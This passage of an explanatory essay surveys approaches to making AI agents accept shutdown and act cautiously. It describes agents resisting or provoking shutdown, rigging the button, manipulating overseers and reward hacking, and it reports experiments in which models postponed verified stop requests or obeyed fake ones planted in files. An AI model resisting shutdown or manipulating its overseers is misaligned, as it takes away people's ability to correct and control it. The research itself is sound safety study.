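| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best option in each column | 18 | 0 | 18 |

If Rob chooses now, it has to pick one row and take the total, so the most it can expect is 10. If it hears the answer first, it can pick the best entry in each column and expect 18. No row's total can exceed the sum of the best entries in each column, however many options and answers there are. Skyrms proves the general case in *The Value of Knowledge*. In the proof, the two expected values differ only in whether the agent takes the maximum before or after adding up over the possible results.

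Good had several forerunners. Skyrms found a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, which was neglected until Torsell drew attention to it, and the statistician L. J. Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954. Ramsey also considered evidence that doesn't settle a question. In his setting, where the best choice shifts smoothly as the probability changes, such evidence has some value unless it is completely irrelevant. A hint about Alice's taste in hotels could therefore be useful to Rob even if it left him far from certain what she wanted.

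The theorem assumes that the observation does not disturb what the agent is trying to find out. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and lights it beforehand to check that it is dry. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will draw the right conclusion from the evidence and then choose the best option. A prisoner who expected a mindworm to make him believe the opposite of every result would have no reason to run the experiment.

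The theorem also depends on how the agent evaluates its options. It fails under evidential decision theory, which judges an option partly by what choosing it would indicate about the world. Skyrms shows this with Newcomb's problem. A chooser sees $1,000 in a transparent box and may take either that and an opaque box, or the opaque box alone. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the chooser would take that box alone. If allowed to look inside the opaque box first, an evidential decision theorist would presumably decline, because anyone who has seen the contents will take both boxes whatever they are, and taking both is a sign that the million isn't there.

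In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem may be false even as ordinary advice to look before one leaps. They would instead advise making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first only when looking is a way to do that. Deferring to a rational person fits this advice well, since the hotel gets booked only if the answer to "Does Alice want it?" is yes.

Unlike learning, deferring restricts what the agent can do afterward. In Good's theorem, the agent sees the evidence and then chooses freely among all its original options. A robot that has deferred must stop if Alice says no. Rob loses nothing by this in the basic game, because it learns for certain from her answer whether the booking is good for her, and would then have made the same choice itself. Neth points out that if her answer might be wrong, Rob could want to hear it without wanting to be bound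 by it.

### What extra doubt costs

If more uncertainty strengthens the incentive to defer, a designer might want to make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows from market research how the value of the robot's action varies across customers. Each customer gives the robot a noisy signal of what the action is worth to them, and the designer chooses how noisy the robot believes that signal to be. If the designer overstates the noise, the robot stays unsure however clearly the customer communicates.

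In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when it had the amount of uncertainty that correct Bayesian updating on the evidence would leave. Adding more uncertainty further strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful. Its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

The number of options matters because a person who can only approve or stop a proposal still depends on the robot to make a good one. Suppose Rob must propose one of several hotels. Alice values one at 30 and each of the others at −10, and Rob's evidence identifies the right one 80% of the time. The table compares using this evidence with proposing a hotel at random.

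| | Expected value if Rob defers | Expected value of the best alternative | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the evidence | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| Ignores it, three hotels | 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Ignores it, ten hotels | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In both cases, ignoring the evidence gives Rob a stronger incentive to defer but makes it much less useful to Alice, because she vetoes most of its proposals and ends up with no hotel. With ten hotels, the incentive rises only from 2 to 3, while Rob's value to her falls from 24 to 3.

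Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent uncertainty about the objective accurately, since an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. They also take their results as evidence that systems that let people switch them off are likely to be less valuable, and that it gets harder to give a system an incentive to allow this as its decisions become more complex. These findings come from a very simple model in which beliefs follow a bell curve, so the sizes of the effects mean little outside it. The underlying difficulty still seems general, because an agent that defers out of uncertainty about the objective is also uncertain about how to help, and a company selling assistants has a commercial reason to reduce that uncertainty.

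### The argument in six premises

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the incentive to defer to the agent's uncertainty about the person's preferences and its assumption that the person is good at choosing in line with them. These are premises 2 and 3 below. The other four are easier to miss because they are part of the game's rules. If all six hold, an agent that aims to satisfy a person's preferences will propose its action and let the person stop it.

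1. The true objective is among the agent's hypotheses. In the game, Nature draws *U* from the same distribution that the robot believes in, so the robot's expectations are right on average. The proof of Theorem 1 uses only the robot's beliefs and would go through even if they were badly wrong, but deferring might then do the person little good. The robot might also see no reason to defer. A Rob that put the hotel's value somewhere between 5 and 60 would have nothing to ask about, even if the booking was in fact worth −30 to Alice.

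2. The agent is still unsure whether the action is good. It isn't enough to be unsure how good the action is. Being torn between 5 and 60 is a great deal of uncertainty, but every value in the range favours booking. The robot has to give some probability to the action being worse than doing nothing and some to its being better. Evidence that rules out one of these possibilities removes the incentive, even if it leaves the exact value open.

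3. The person's decision tracks the true objective. Theorem 1 assumes that the person approves every good action and stops every bad one. A decision that was unconnected with *U* would be no better than lightning. Between these extremes lie people who are usually right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 2 weighs their mistakes against the robot's uncertainty. The incentive depends on the robot's opinion of the person, so a robot that wrongly believed Alice to be careless could bypass her even if her judgement was excellent.

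4. The agent gains from free information. The game assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and that waiting costs nothing. Good's theorem adds that the agent must be certain it will handle the evidence properly. An agent with a different rule for making decisions might prefer not to know, and then it might not ask.

5. The agent cannot influence what it will learn. In the game, deferring simply informs the person of the plan, and the robot has no choice about how to put it. A real assistant could describe the hotel so flatteringly that Alice would approve it whether or not it suited her. Neth also notes that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and warns that Rob may have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy.

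6. The person's decision is the agent's only source of evidence. This is stronger than Russell's principle that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences, which would let a robot learn from anything people do. In the game it can learn only by giving the person a chance to press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

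## How uncertainty differs from rewarding the behaviour directly

A designer who doubts any of the six premises may prefer to reward the wanted behaviour directly. The agent then takes the reward as given, including any terms for obeying or stopping. The simplest version rewards the agent whenever somebody switches it off.

### Paying for shutdown

Suppose an agent is certain that finishing its task is worth 10, and it receives a reward *c* if somebody switches it off first. If *c* is below 10, the agent does better by finishing, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It has a reason to provoke a shutdown if *c* is above 10, and is indifferent only if *c* is exactly 10.

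Soares and colleagues proved that an agent is willing to give up some value to prevent a shutdown if the reward for shutting down is low enough, and to cause one if the reward is high enough. Their agent acts once before the programmers decide whether to press the shutdown button and once afterwards. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they will press it. The agent can lower the chance to 10% by reassuring them or raise it to 70% by alarming them, but the effort of doing either reduces the value of the finished task to 9.

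| Agent's choice | Expected utility | If *c* = 5 | If *c* = 9 | If *c* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the programmers alone | 6 + 0.4*c* | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| Reassure them | 8.1 + 0.1*c* | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Alarm them | 2.7 + 0.7*c* | 6.2 | 9.0 | 11.1 |

Any reward between 7 and 11 keeps this agent from interfering, because the agent would lose more by interfering than it would gain. If it would lose only 0.1 by interfering, the reward has to lie between 9.7 and 10.1. A more capable agent can probably interfere while losing less, which leaves the designer less room for error.

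If *c* is set too high, an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm to make people press it, as Soares and colleagues point out. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, accept this risk and defend agents whose goal is to be shut down. They argue that such an agent, if it escaped control, would shut itself down rather than hurt anyone, and that the incentive to manipulate people is less serious than it looks. But it is hard to get any work out of such an agent. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes one whose rewards are negative everywhere except in the shutdown state, and it shuts down as soon as it can. To be useful, a shutdown-seeking agent must be unable to reach the button while it works, and manipulating people may then be its quickest way to get the button pressed.

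A payment that makes an agent indifferent to shutdown can stop working when the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. If continuing is now worth 15, a payment of 10 is too small and the agent resists shutdown. If it instead loses money and continuing is worth only 4, the same payment gives it a reason to seek shutdown. No fixed payment works in both cases, and the designer generally doesn't know in advance what the agent will come to expect.

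### Compensation that tracks the value of continuing

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the designer writes down a normal utility function *U*N, a second one *U*S that rewards shutting down properly, and a correction *f* that the agent receives if somebody presses the button:

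*f*(*a*) = E[*U*N if nobody presses, after action *a*] − E[*U*S if somebody presses, after action *a*]

The correction makes the two cases equally good in expectation, whatever the agent does first. After the lottery win, continuing is worth 15. If shutting down is worth 2 under *U*S, the correction adds 13, so the total is also 15. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent can no longer affect the correction, so it maximises *U*S and shuts down. Before then, it will not accept even a small loss just to change the chance of a press.

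Unfortunately, the agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that leaving out the stop command saves it 0.01 and lowers the *U*S value of any shutdown by 1,000. The correction grows by 1,000.01 to restore the balance, so the agent will leave out the stop command, because it scores 0.01 higher even if somebody does press the button.

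The agent also has a reason to make sure the button is pressed when it is unlucky. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The correction then gives the agent 10 on tails too, so it builds the arm. An agent without access to the button could instead commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so that people would press the button. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of calculating the expectations might remove this incentive, but they saw the unstoppable machinery as the harder problem.

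Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested a cruder version, in which the added reward equals what the agent would expect to receive once it has reached the button. The agent can still avoid reaching the button, and it gains slightly by dismantling the button if the parts have another use. Exact indifference also often leaves the agent's choice undefined, because the agent has no reason to prefer either course.

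### Putting shutdown first

A designer who ranks obedience above everything else doesn't have to decide how much to reward it. Benavoli and colleagues begin with a robot that separately learns a person's preferences about a task and about shutdown, then adds the two scores. This cannot work because the value of shutdown has to depend on the instruction, and this robot gives staying on the same score whether the person says "shut down" or "stay on". They also argue that no finite score for obeying is large enough, since a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh it.

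Benavoli and colleagues' solution is a lexicographic preference. The robot compares its options on obedience first, and considers the task only when choosing between equally obedient options. This method is compatible with uncertainty about the objective, because the robot can still be unsure what the person wants from the task. They acknowledge that such a dependence on the instruction is simple to state but hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

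Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gets a similar ranking with ordinary finite numbers. The agent has five utility functions, for deferring, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. It adds them up with weights that give the earlier ones priority. Deferring scores +1, while acting without permission or switching itself off scores −1. Because the task's utility has a known limit, a large enough weight on deferring ensures that it always takes priority. If deferring and the task were the only considerations, and the task's utility ranged from −10 to 10, any weight above 10 on deferring would be enough.

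This avoids the trouble with *c*, because the agent earns its point by waiting, whatever the person then says, so provoking a refusal would not increase that part of its reward. Nayebi proved that in a one-step off-switch game the best policy waits, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and then does as well at the task as those constraints allow. The result holds even if the person often makes mistakes, whereas Rob would stop deferring to Alice if she were careless enough.

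Nayebi also proved that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent that obeys a careless person can do a great deal of harm with her permission. To guarantee that people are no worse off on average, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer always stops the agent when her evidence favours stopping, and that an immediate shutdown does no harm on average. The designer also has to define deferring, truth and irreversible effects correctly. If the agent learns these definitions, the size of its errors limits its chance of failing, but the one-step proof needs the learned utility to be nearly right in every possible history, including rare ones. If an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever stop being corrigible, although Nayebi identifies cases with a limited time horizon that an auditor can check.

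A strict ranking also has a drawback when nothing goes wrong. Soares and colleagues remark that an agent that protected its shutdown behaviour above all else might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. Any tiny improvement in obedience would justify giving up the whole task, for the same reason that treating a lie as infinitely bad determined Doug's choice.

### An agent that doesn't compare long runs with short ones

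In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves which assumptions lead to trouble and asks which of them a designer could drop. The first theorem shows that an agent with a preference about shutdown will act on it. The second shows why a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Thornley considers an agent that discovers from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, which gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer within each length, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the pairs. For example, if it were indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and both 3 and 4 facts in a long run, it would also be indifferent between 3 and 4 facts in a long run, which contradicts its preference for more facts.

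The third theorem concerns patience. In Thornley's example, a patient agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, so it would give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second. More patient agents would give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

The second and third theorems both assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes dropping this assumption. The agent has preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition called POST. Between runs of different lengths it has a preference gap, which, unlike indifference, remains when one option improves slightly. An agent that is indifferent between shutdown and a task worth 10 starts to resist shutdown as soon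 as the task is worth 10.1, while an agent with a gap between them still has no preference.

POST and some further conditions imply that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is. Suppose the agent will have found 50 facts if somebody stops it early and 150 if it runs to the end, and the two outcomes are equally likely. It could prevent the early stop, but the effort would leave it with 10 fewer facts. An ordinary agent compares an average of 100 facts with a certain 140 and blocks the shutdown. For Thornley's agent, blocking the shutdown would mean 40 facts instead of 50 in a short run and 140 instead of 150 in a long one, so it does not block it.

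In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose instilling POST with a training reward called DReST, which gives the agent less reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. Someone still has to write a reward function, but its purpose is to shape the agent's preferences during training.

The main known weakness is lost performance. In experiments Thorstad discusses, Carissa Cullen and colleagues used DReST to train agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents did close to the best possible for whatever length they ran, and chose between lengths almost at random. Thorstad imagines a two-step game in which pressing a button adds three more steps and brings a second coin within reach. An ordinary agent presses the button, but an agent trained to be neutral presses it only about half the time, and would do the same if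 the longer game offered a thousand coins. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they end up in jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness departs from the ordinary meaning for this reason. Thornley maintains that such agents can still be useful, which is plausible for jobs where running longer isn't part of doing well.

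Theorists also disagree over whether the gaps make an agent exploitable. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that gaps lead an agent to play strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some available alternative whatever happens. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems against that claim.

### The methods compared

| | Objective uncertainty | Fixed payment | Utility indifference | Strict priority | Preference gaps (POST) |
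|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer must get right | The hypotheses, the prior and the model of how people decide | The value of continuing, at every moment | What a proper shutdown is, and how to make it outlast the agent's own changes | What counts as a command, a lie or an irreversible effect | Training that produces the gaps and keeps them in new situations |
| Response to the reason for a shutdown | Treats the decision as evidence | None | None | None, unless the agent is also unsure about the task | None |
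| Effect of higher stakes | Depends on the balance of possible good and harm | A valuable task outweighs the payment | The correction keeps pace | None, if the ranking holds | None between different lengths |
| Effect of learning the objective | Usually weakens the incentive | May upset the balance | None | None | None |
| Typical cost of a mistake | The agent bypasses someone who is right | It resists or provokes shutdown | It rigs the button or builds machines that don't stop | It puts a wrong rule above everything else | It resists after all, or gives up useful work |

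The second row shows the largest difference in everyday use. If Alice refuses the hotel because it is too expensive, Rob lowers its estimate of how much she likes such hotels and proposes something else tomorrow. An agent that is only compensated for the refusal learns nothing about hotels and may propose the same one again. But because Rob's decision to stop depends on what it infers from the refusal, it might book anyway if it thought Alice had misread the price, whereas an agent with a strict priority would obey.

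Rob's incentive to defer also depends on the stakes. If every possible value of the booking were a hundred times larger, his gain from deferring would rise from 8 to 800, and the annoyance of interrupting Alice would matter even less. Raising only the good outcomes reduces the gain, as when Rob became 90% sure that she would like the hotel and it fell to 0.5. So an uncertain agent is most cautious when an action could be very bad as well as very good, which is roughly what a person would want. Utility indifference and strict priority give the same protection in trivial cases as in grave ones. This is wasteful in trivial cases, but unlike Rob's caution, the protection doesn't disappear when the agent becomes confident.

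The two approaches also differ in whether the agent can recover from a mistake. Alice's answers can correct a poor prior, provided the truth is among Rob's hypotheses (Carey's tests of faulty agents show how badly things can go when it isn't), but nothing an agent observes will correct a wrong value of *c* unless its designer has built it to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.

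### Is the difference only one of degree?

The designer of an uncertain agent still has to specify a prior, and the agent takes that prior as given, just as another agent takes its reward as given. In the hotel game, a fixed reward can reproduce Rob's behaviour exactly. The designer could set the rewards to the averages from Rob's calculation: 30 for booking after a yes, −20 for booking after a no, 10 for booking without asking and 0 for not booking. An assistant with this reward is not uncertain about its objective, but it asks and obeys whenever Rob would.

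A designer could do the same for any Bayesian agent by listing everything it might see and do, with the average value the agent would calculate for each entry after updating. Any behaviour that an uncertain agent shows could therefore be produced without uncertainty. But outside a toy example the list would be too long to write, and it would be wrong wherever the designer had failed to foresee something. Suppose Alice starts clicking yes without reading. If Rob's model of her includes this, it treats her yes as uninformative and values the booking at 10. The assistant with the list still counts 30 for a yes, so it has an incentive to ask her when she isn't paying attention. The designer could add entries for inattention and then flattery, but would be writing out by hand what Rob calculates from its prior and its model of Alice.

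A prior can also need less precise tuning than a fixed reward. Suppose waiting for Alice lowers Rob's payoff by 1, and his beliefs are spread evenly around an average of 10. Rob will then defer to a rational Alice if the range is any wider than about −9 to 29. A fixed reward, by contrast, has to be exactly right once Rob loses little by interfering. This advantage isn't unique to uncertainty, because Nayebi's weights also only need to be large enough. Nor does every prior work, since one that runs from 5 to 60 gives no protection.

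Making an agent uncertain about its objective differs only in degree from rewarding the behaviour directly in how much the designer must specify and how precisely. The two approaches differ more sharply in whether the agent later has a reason to use information about the designer's mistakes. An uncertain agent has one, at least for mistakes its hypotheses allow for, while an agent with a fixed reward has one only if the reward happens to provide it.

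### How hard is the shutdown problem?

The problem all these methods address may be easier than their inventors suppose. Thorstad (2026) considers a narrower task than Thornley does, which is to design a competent agent that will stop when asked, if its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show that this is difficult.

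Thorstad objects to the first theorem with the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. The theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop is a credible sign that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that takes it as such may then prefer shutdown. Thorstad credits this argument to the work on assistance games. The theorem also assumes that an agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences, but an agent that cared about people's wishes would care whether it had ignored a request.

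Thorstad also criticises a theorem from Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. If a reward function favours shutdown there, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting will make a patient enough agent avoid shutdown, since it can collect the larger reward repeatedly. If training makes all reward functions that fit the training data equally likely, and there are many states to revisit, shutdown-averse agents far outnumber the others. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, because an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never met one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* similarly argues, against Turner and colleagues, that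 knowing what most changes to an agent's values would lead to tells us little about how the agent will behave.

Thornley already answered part of this in a 2024 paper. A trainer can penalise an agent for blocking the button, but a capable agent could also use misleading arguments, build a decoy button or get other agents to do the blocking. Nobody can yet tell whether training has produced a general aversion to all such methods or only aversions to the ones that came up in training. The aversion might also be too weak to hold when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad replies that a trainer needs this special aversion only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore an urgent request to stop. An agent can fall well short of doing everything people want without being that indifferent to them.

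None of the theorems settles the central question, which is whether a concern for people's wishes, learned in ordinary situations, will hold in extraordinary ones. Thorstad shows that they don't prove the problem is hard, but that doesn't mean it is easy. The argument that a request is evidence depends on premises 2 and 3, because an agent that is sure its plan is good, or that thinks the person asking is confused, will learn little from being asked.

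More recent experiments partly support both sides. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work and gave the agents a tool for checking that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the agents failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, at 11.7% on the command-line tasks. These low rates are what Thorstad would expect when the request is clear, although none of the tests involved a catastrophe.

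In the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine, so not all of the remaining failures were misunderstandings. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". In all three settings, agents resisted least when the request said that the task had been cancelled. That fits the argument about fixed goals, since an agent has little to gain by finishing a task that nobody wants any more. It would also fit an agent that responds to good reasons, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

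Without the checking tool, failures to comply on the command-line tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from zero to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in the files that agents read during a task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had nearly always obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Qwen stopped for none. An agent that put shutdown commands above everything else would need a reliable way to check them, or anyone who could imitate one could stop it.

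## Caution when there is nobody to ask

A stop request can restrain an agent only if somebody is there to make it. Often the owner is away, or the decision is one of thousands that nobody will review. Uncertainty about the objective can still make the agent cautious in two ways. The agent may gain by delaying an irreversible step until it knows more, and a designer can have it give extra weight to hypotheses about the objective under which an action would turn out badly.

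### Waiting before an irreversible step

Suppose a robot is looking after a garden while the owner is away, and could cut down an old tree. Cutting it down is worth 10 if the owner wants more light and −6 if she is fond of the tree, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The robot thinks the two cases are equally likely. Cutting the tree down today has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2, so a robot that had to decide today would do so. But the owner's plans for the garden will arrive next week and show which case is true. A robot that waits will cut the tree down only if she wants more light, so waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, minus any loss from the delay. Waiting is therefore better if that loss is less than 3, which is the expected loss the robot avoids by not cutting down a tree she is fond of.

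This robot can gain from waiting even though it has no particular dislike of risk. As the OECD explains in its account of cost-benefit analysis, that gain depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. If the robot could put the tree back without any loss, it could fell the tree today and undo the mistake next week. If no plans were coming, the robot would only face the same uncertain choice later.

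The evidence also has to be good enough to change the decision. If the plans pointed to the right answer only 80% of the time, waiting would be worth 3.4, and the robot would accept a delay that reduced the payoff by up to 1.4. At 60%, it would fell the tree whatever the plans showed, so it would gain nothing by waiting for them.

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked this out in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for wild land whose future value as wilderness is uncertain. A planner who preserves the land can still build on it later, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. Preservation therefore has extra value for a planner who expects to learn more, and a project may be worth postponing even if its expected benefits exceed its costs. They called this quasi-option value, because economists already used "option value" for a value that comes from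 risk aversion. Henry made a similar argument in the same year.

The calculation is the same as for Rob and the hotel, but the evidence can come from any source. The garden robot can read the plans itself, so its reason for waiting doesn't give anyone the power to stop it.

### Keeping options open for unknown tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, applied a similar idea to agents that cause damage their designers forgot to forbid. They reasoned that breaking a vase matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. Their agent therefore acts as if a second, unknown task will follow the present one in the same environment. Besides its ordinary reward, it receives a bonus based on how quickly it could reach each possible goal from its current state, with all goals weighted equally. A goal it can no longer reach adds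 nothing to the bonus.

A simpler bonus rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting point. This fails when the task requires something irreversible. A cook who has to break eggs for an omelette loses the bonus with the first egg, so the bonus no longer discourages other irreversible damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire. Krakovna and colleagues compared the methods in small grid worlds. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per run.

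| Bonus | Breaks a vase | Pushes a box into a corner | Gets boxes stuck in a two-box game | Takes a person's sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Future tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it. Eaten sushi can't be used in a future task, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues limit the agent's bonus to future tasks that would still have been possible if it had done nothing. They proved that this works in environments without chance events, but the designer has to define "doing nothing", which isn't always obvious. The exact method also ran out of memory in a three-box game, where an approximate version got about one box stuck per run, compared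 with three for an agent without the bonus.

Uncertainty motivates this method, but the agent itself is sure of its objective. It takes the bonus and the equal weights as given and never learns which future tasks are likely, so the method is a form of explicit reward specification. The sushi result is still a warning about agents that are uncertain, because an agent can keep its own options open by taking options away from people. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes agents that take account of what others may want to do later.

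### Treating the written reward as evidence

If no more evidence is coming, an agent that maximises expected utility acts on the average reward function, and its uncertainty makes no difference. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to make such an agent cautious. The agent treats the reward function it was given as evidence of what the designer wanted, then plans for the worst of the plausible interpretations.

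In their example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The engineer expects only grass and dirt, but the robot later meets lava, and the reward function gives lava an arbitrary score. The robot handles this in five steps.

1. The reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as how many squares of grass and dirt it crosses. The robot knows the weights the designer wrote, *w̃*, but not the true weights, *w*.
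2. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment if it simply followed *w̃*. The average features of that behaviour are *φ̃*.
3. For each candidate *w*, it calculates how good that behaviour would be, *w* · *φ̃*. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind, so that *P*(*w̃* | *w*) = exp(β *w* · *φ̃*) / *Z*(*w*). A higher β means a more reliable designer, and *Z*(*w*) adds up the same expression over every reward the designer could have written.
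4. It multiplies this by the prior and rescales, which gives a probability for each candidate.
5. It draws a sample of candidates and chooses the route whose worst score across the sample is highest.

Computing *Z*(*w*) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward function, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it. One of their methods treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations of good behaviour, where β sets the number of demonstrations.

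The training environment contains no lava, so *φ̃* contains none either, and every weight on lava explains the designer's choice equally well. The robot learns about grass and dirt but remains as unsure about lava as before. Suppose it considers crossing one square of lava equally likely to be worth 5 or −5, and going round to be worth −1. Crossing is worth 0 on average, so a robot that compares averages drives into the lava, whereas one that compares worst cases goes round because −1 is better than −5. The robot therefore needs the fifth step to be cautious, even though the first four give it the right uncertainty.

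Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on maps that had no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. A robot that followed the written reward literally would drive through the lava, and the method helped the robot avoid it. In another test, two sensors always gave matching readings in training, but on lava one detected grass and the other detected the target. The literal robot could be drawn to the lava, while the robot using the method headed for a target that both sensors detected.

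They then removed the label for lava and gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each square. The method still helped, but it did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The designer in these tests was a simple program and the maps were tiny, so the results show that the inference can work, but not how well it would handle a human designer's mistakes.

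### Pessimism in language-model training

Developers of language models have a similar problem with written rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. It can also learn to exploit the reward model's errors (reward hacking). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most RLHF systems in 2026 guard against this by penalising the language model for moving too far from a reference model. Other such safeguards have often disappeared by the next generation of models.

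A penalty on distance doesn't depend on which scores are doubtful. To identify the doubtful ones, researchers train an ensemble of several reward models and treat their scores as rival hypotheses. If eight of ten models give a flattering answer 5 points and two give it −5, while all ten give a plain answer 2, then the flattering answer's score is the doubtful one.

| Rule for combining the scores | Flattering answer | Plain answer | Winner |
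|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2 | Flattering |
| Lowest score | −5 | 2 | Plain |
| Mean minus a quarter of the variance | −1 | 2 | Plain |

Coste and colleagues introduced these rules for RLHF. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

score = −*t* · log(average of e^(−*r*/*t*))

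Here *r* is the score from each model. The formula gives the result of letting an adversary shift probability towards the models with lower scores, subject to a penalty set by *t*. If the penalty is very high, the result is the mean, and as the penalty falls towards zero, the result approaches the lowest score. At *t* = 2, the flattering answer scores about −1.8. The variance rule is exact only if the scores follow a bell curve, and otherwise its result can be far too low. At *t* = 0.5, the variance rule gives the flattering answer −13, although no model scored it below −5.

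Removing the two minus signs makes the formula reward uncertainty, and at *t* = 2 the flattering answer rises to about 4.6. Doubt about the reward can therefore make a system more or less cautious, depending on the rule its designer chooses. The pessimistic version also requires that the spread of scores reflect how wrong the scores are likely to be. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in the estimated variance at about 71% for an ensemble of five.

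Recent experiments are encouraging. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a language model trained with a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic did better without the usual distance penalty than with it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives less weight to rewards that are probably unreliable, and reports less reward hacking and better answers on three datasets. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends worst-case scoring to a method that trains on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

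In all this work, the uncertainty is part of the training process. The finished language model need not be uncertain about its objective, and these methods give it no reason to ask or wait.

### When pessimism prevents useful action

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will miss good things too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as lava. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be an important remedy, but this only works when there is somebody to ask.

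Judging by the worst case also ignores probabilities. If the garden robot is 99% sure that the owner wants the tree gone, felling it is worth 9.84 on average, but the worst case is still −6, so the robot leaves it standing. The more hypotheses an agent considers, the more likely it is that any given action is bad under at least one of them. A variance penalty is less extreme. With the weight of one quarter used above, the robot would fell the tree if it were 99% sure and leave it if it were 50% sure.

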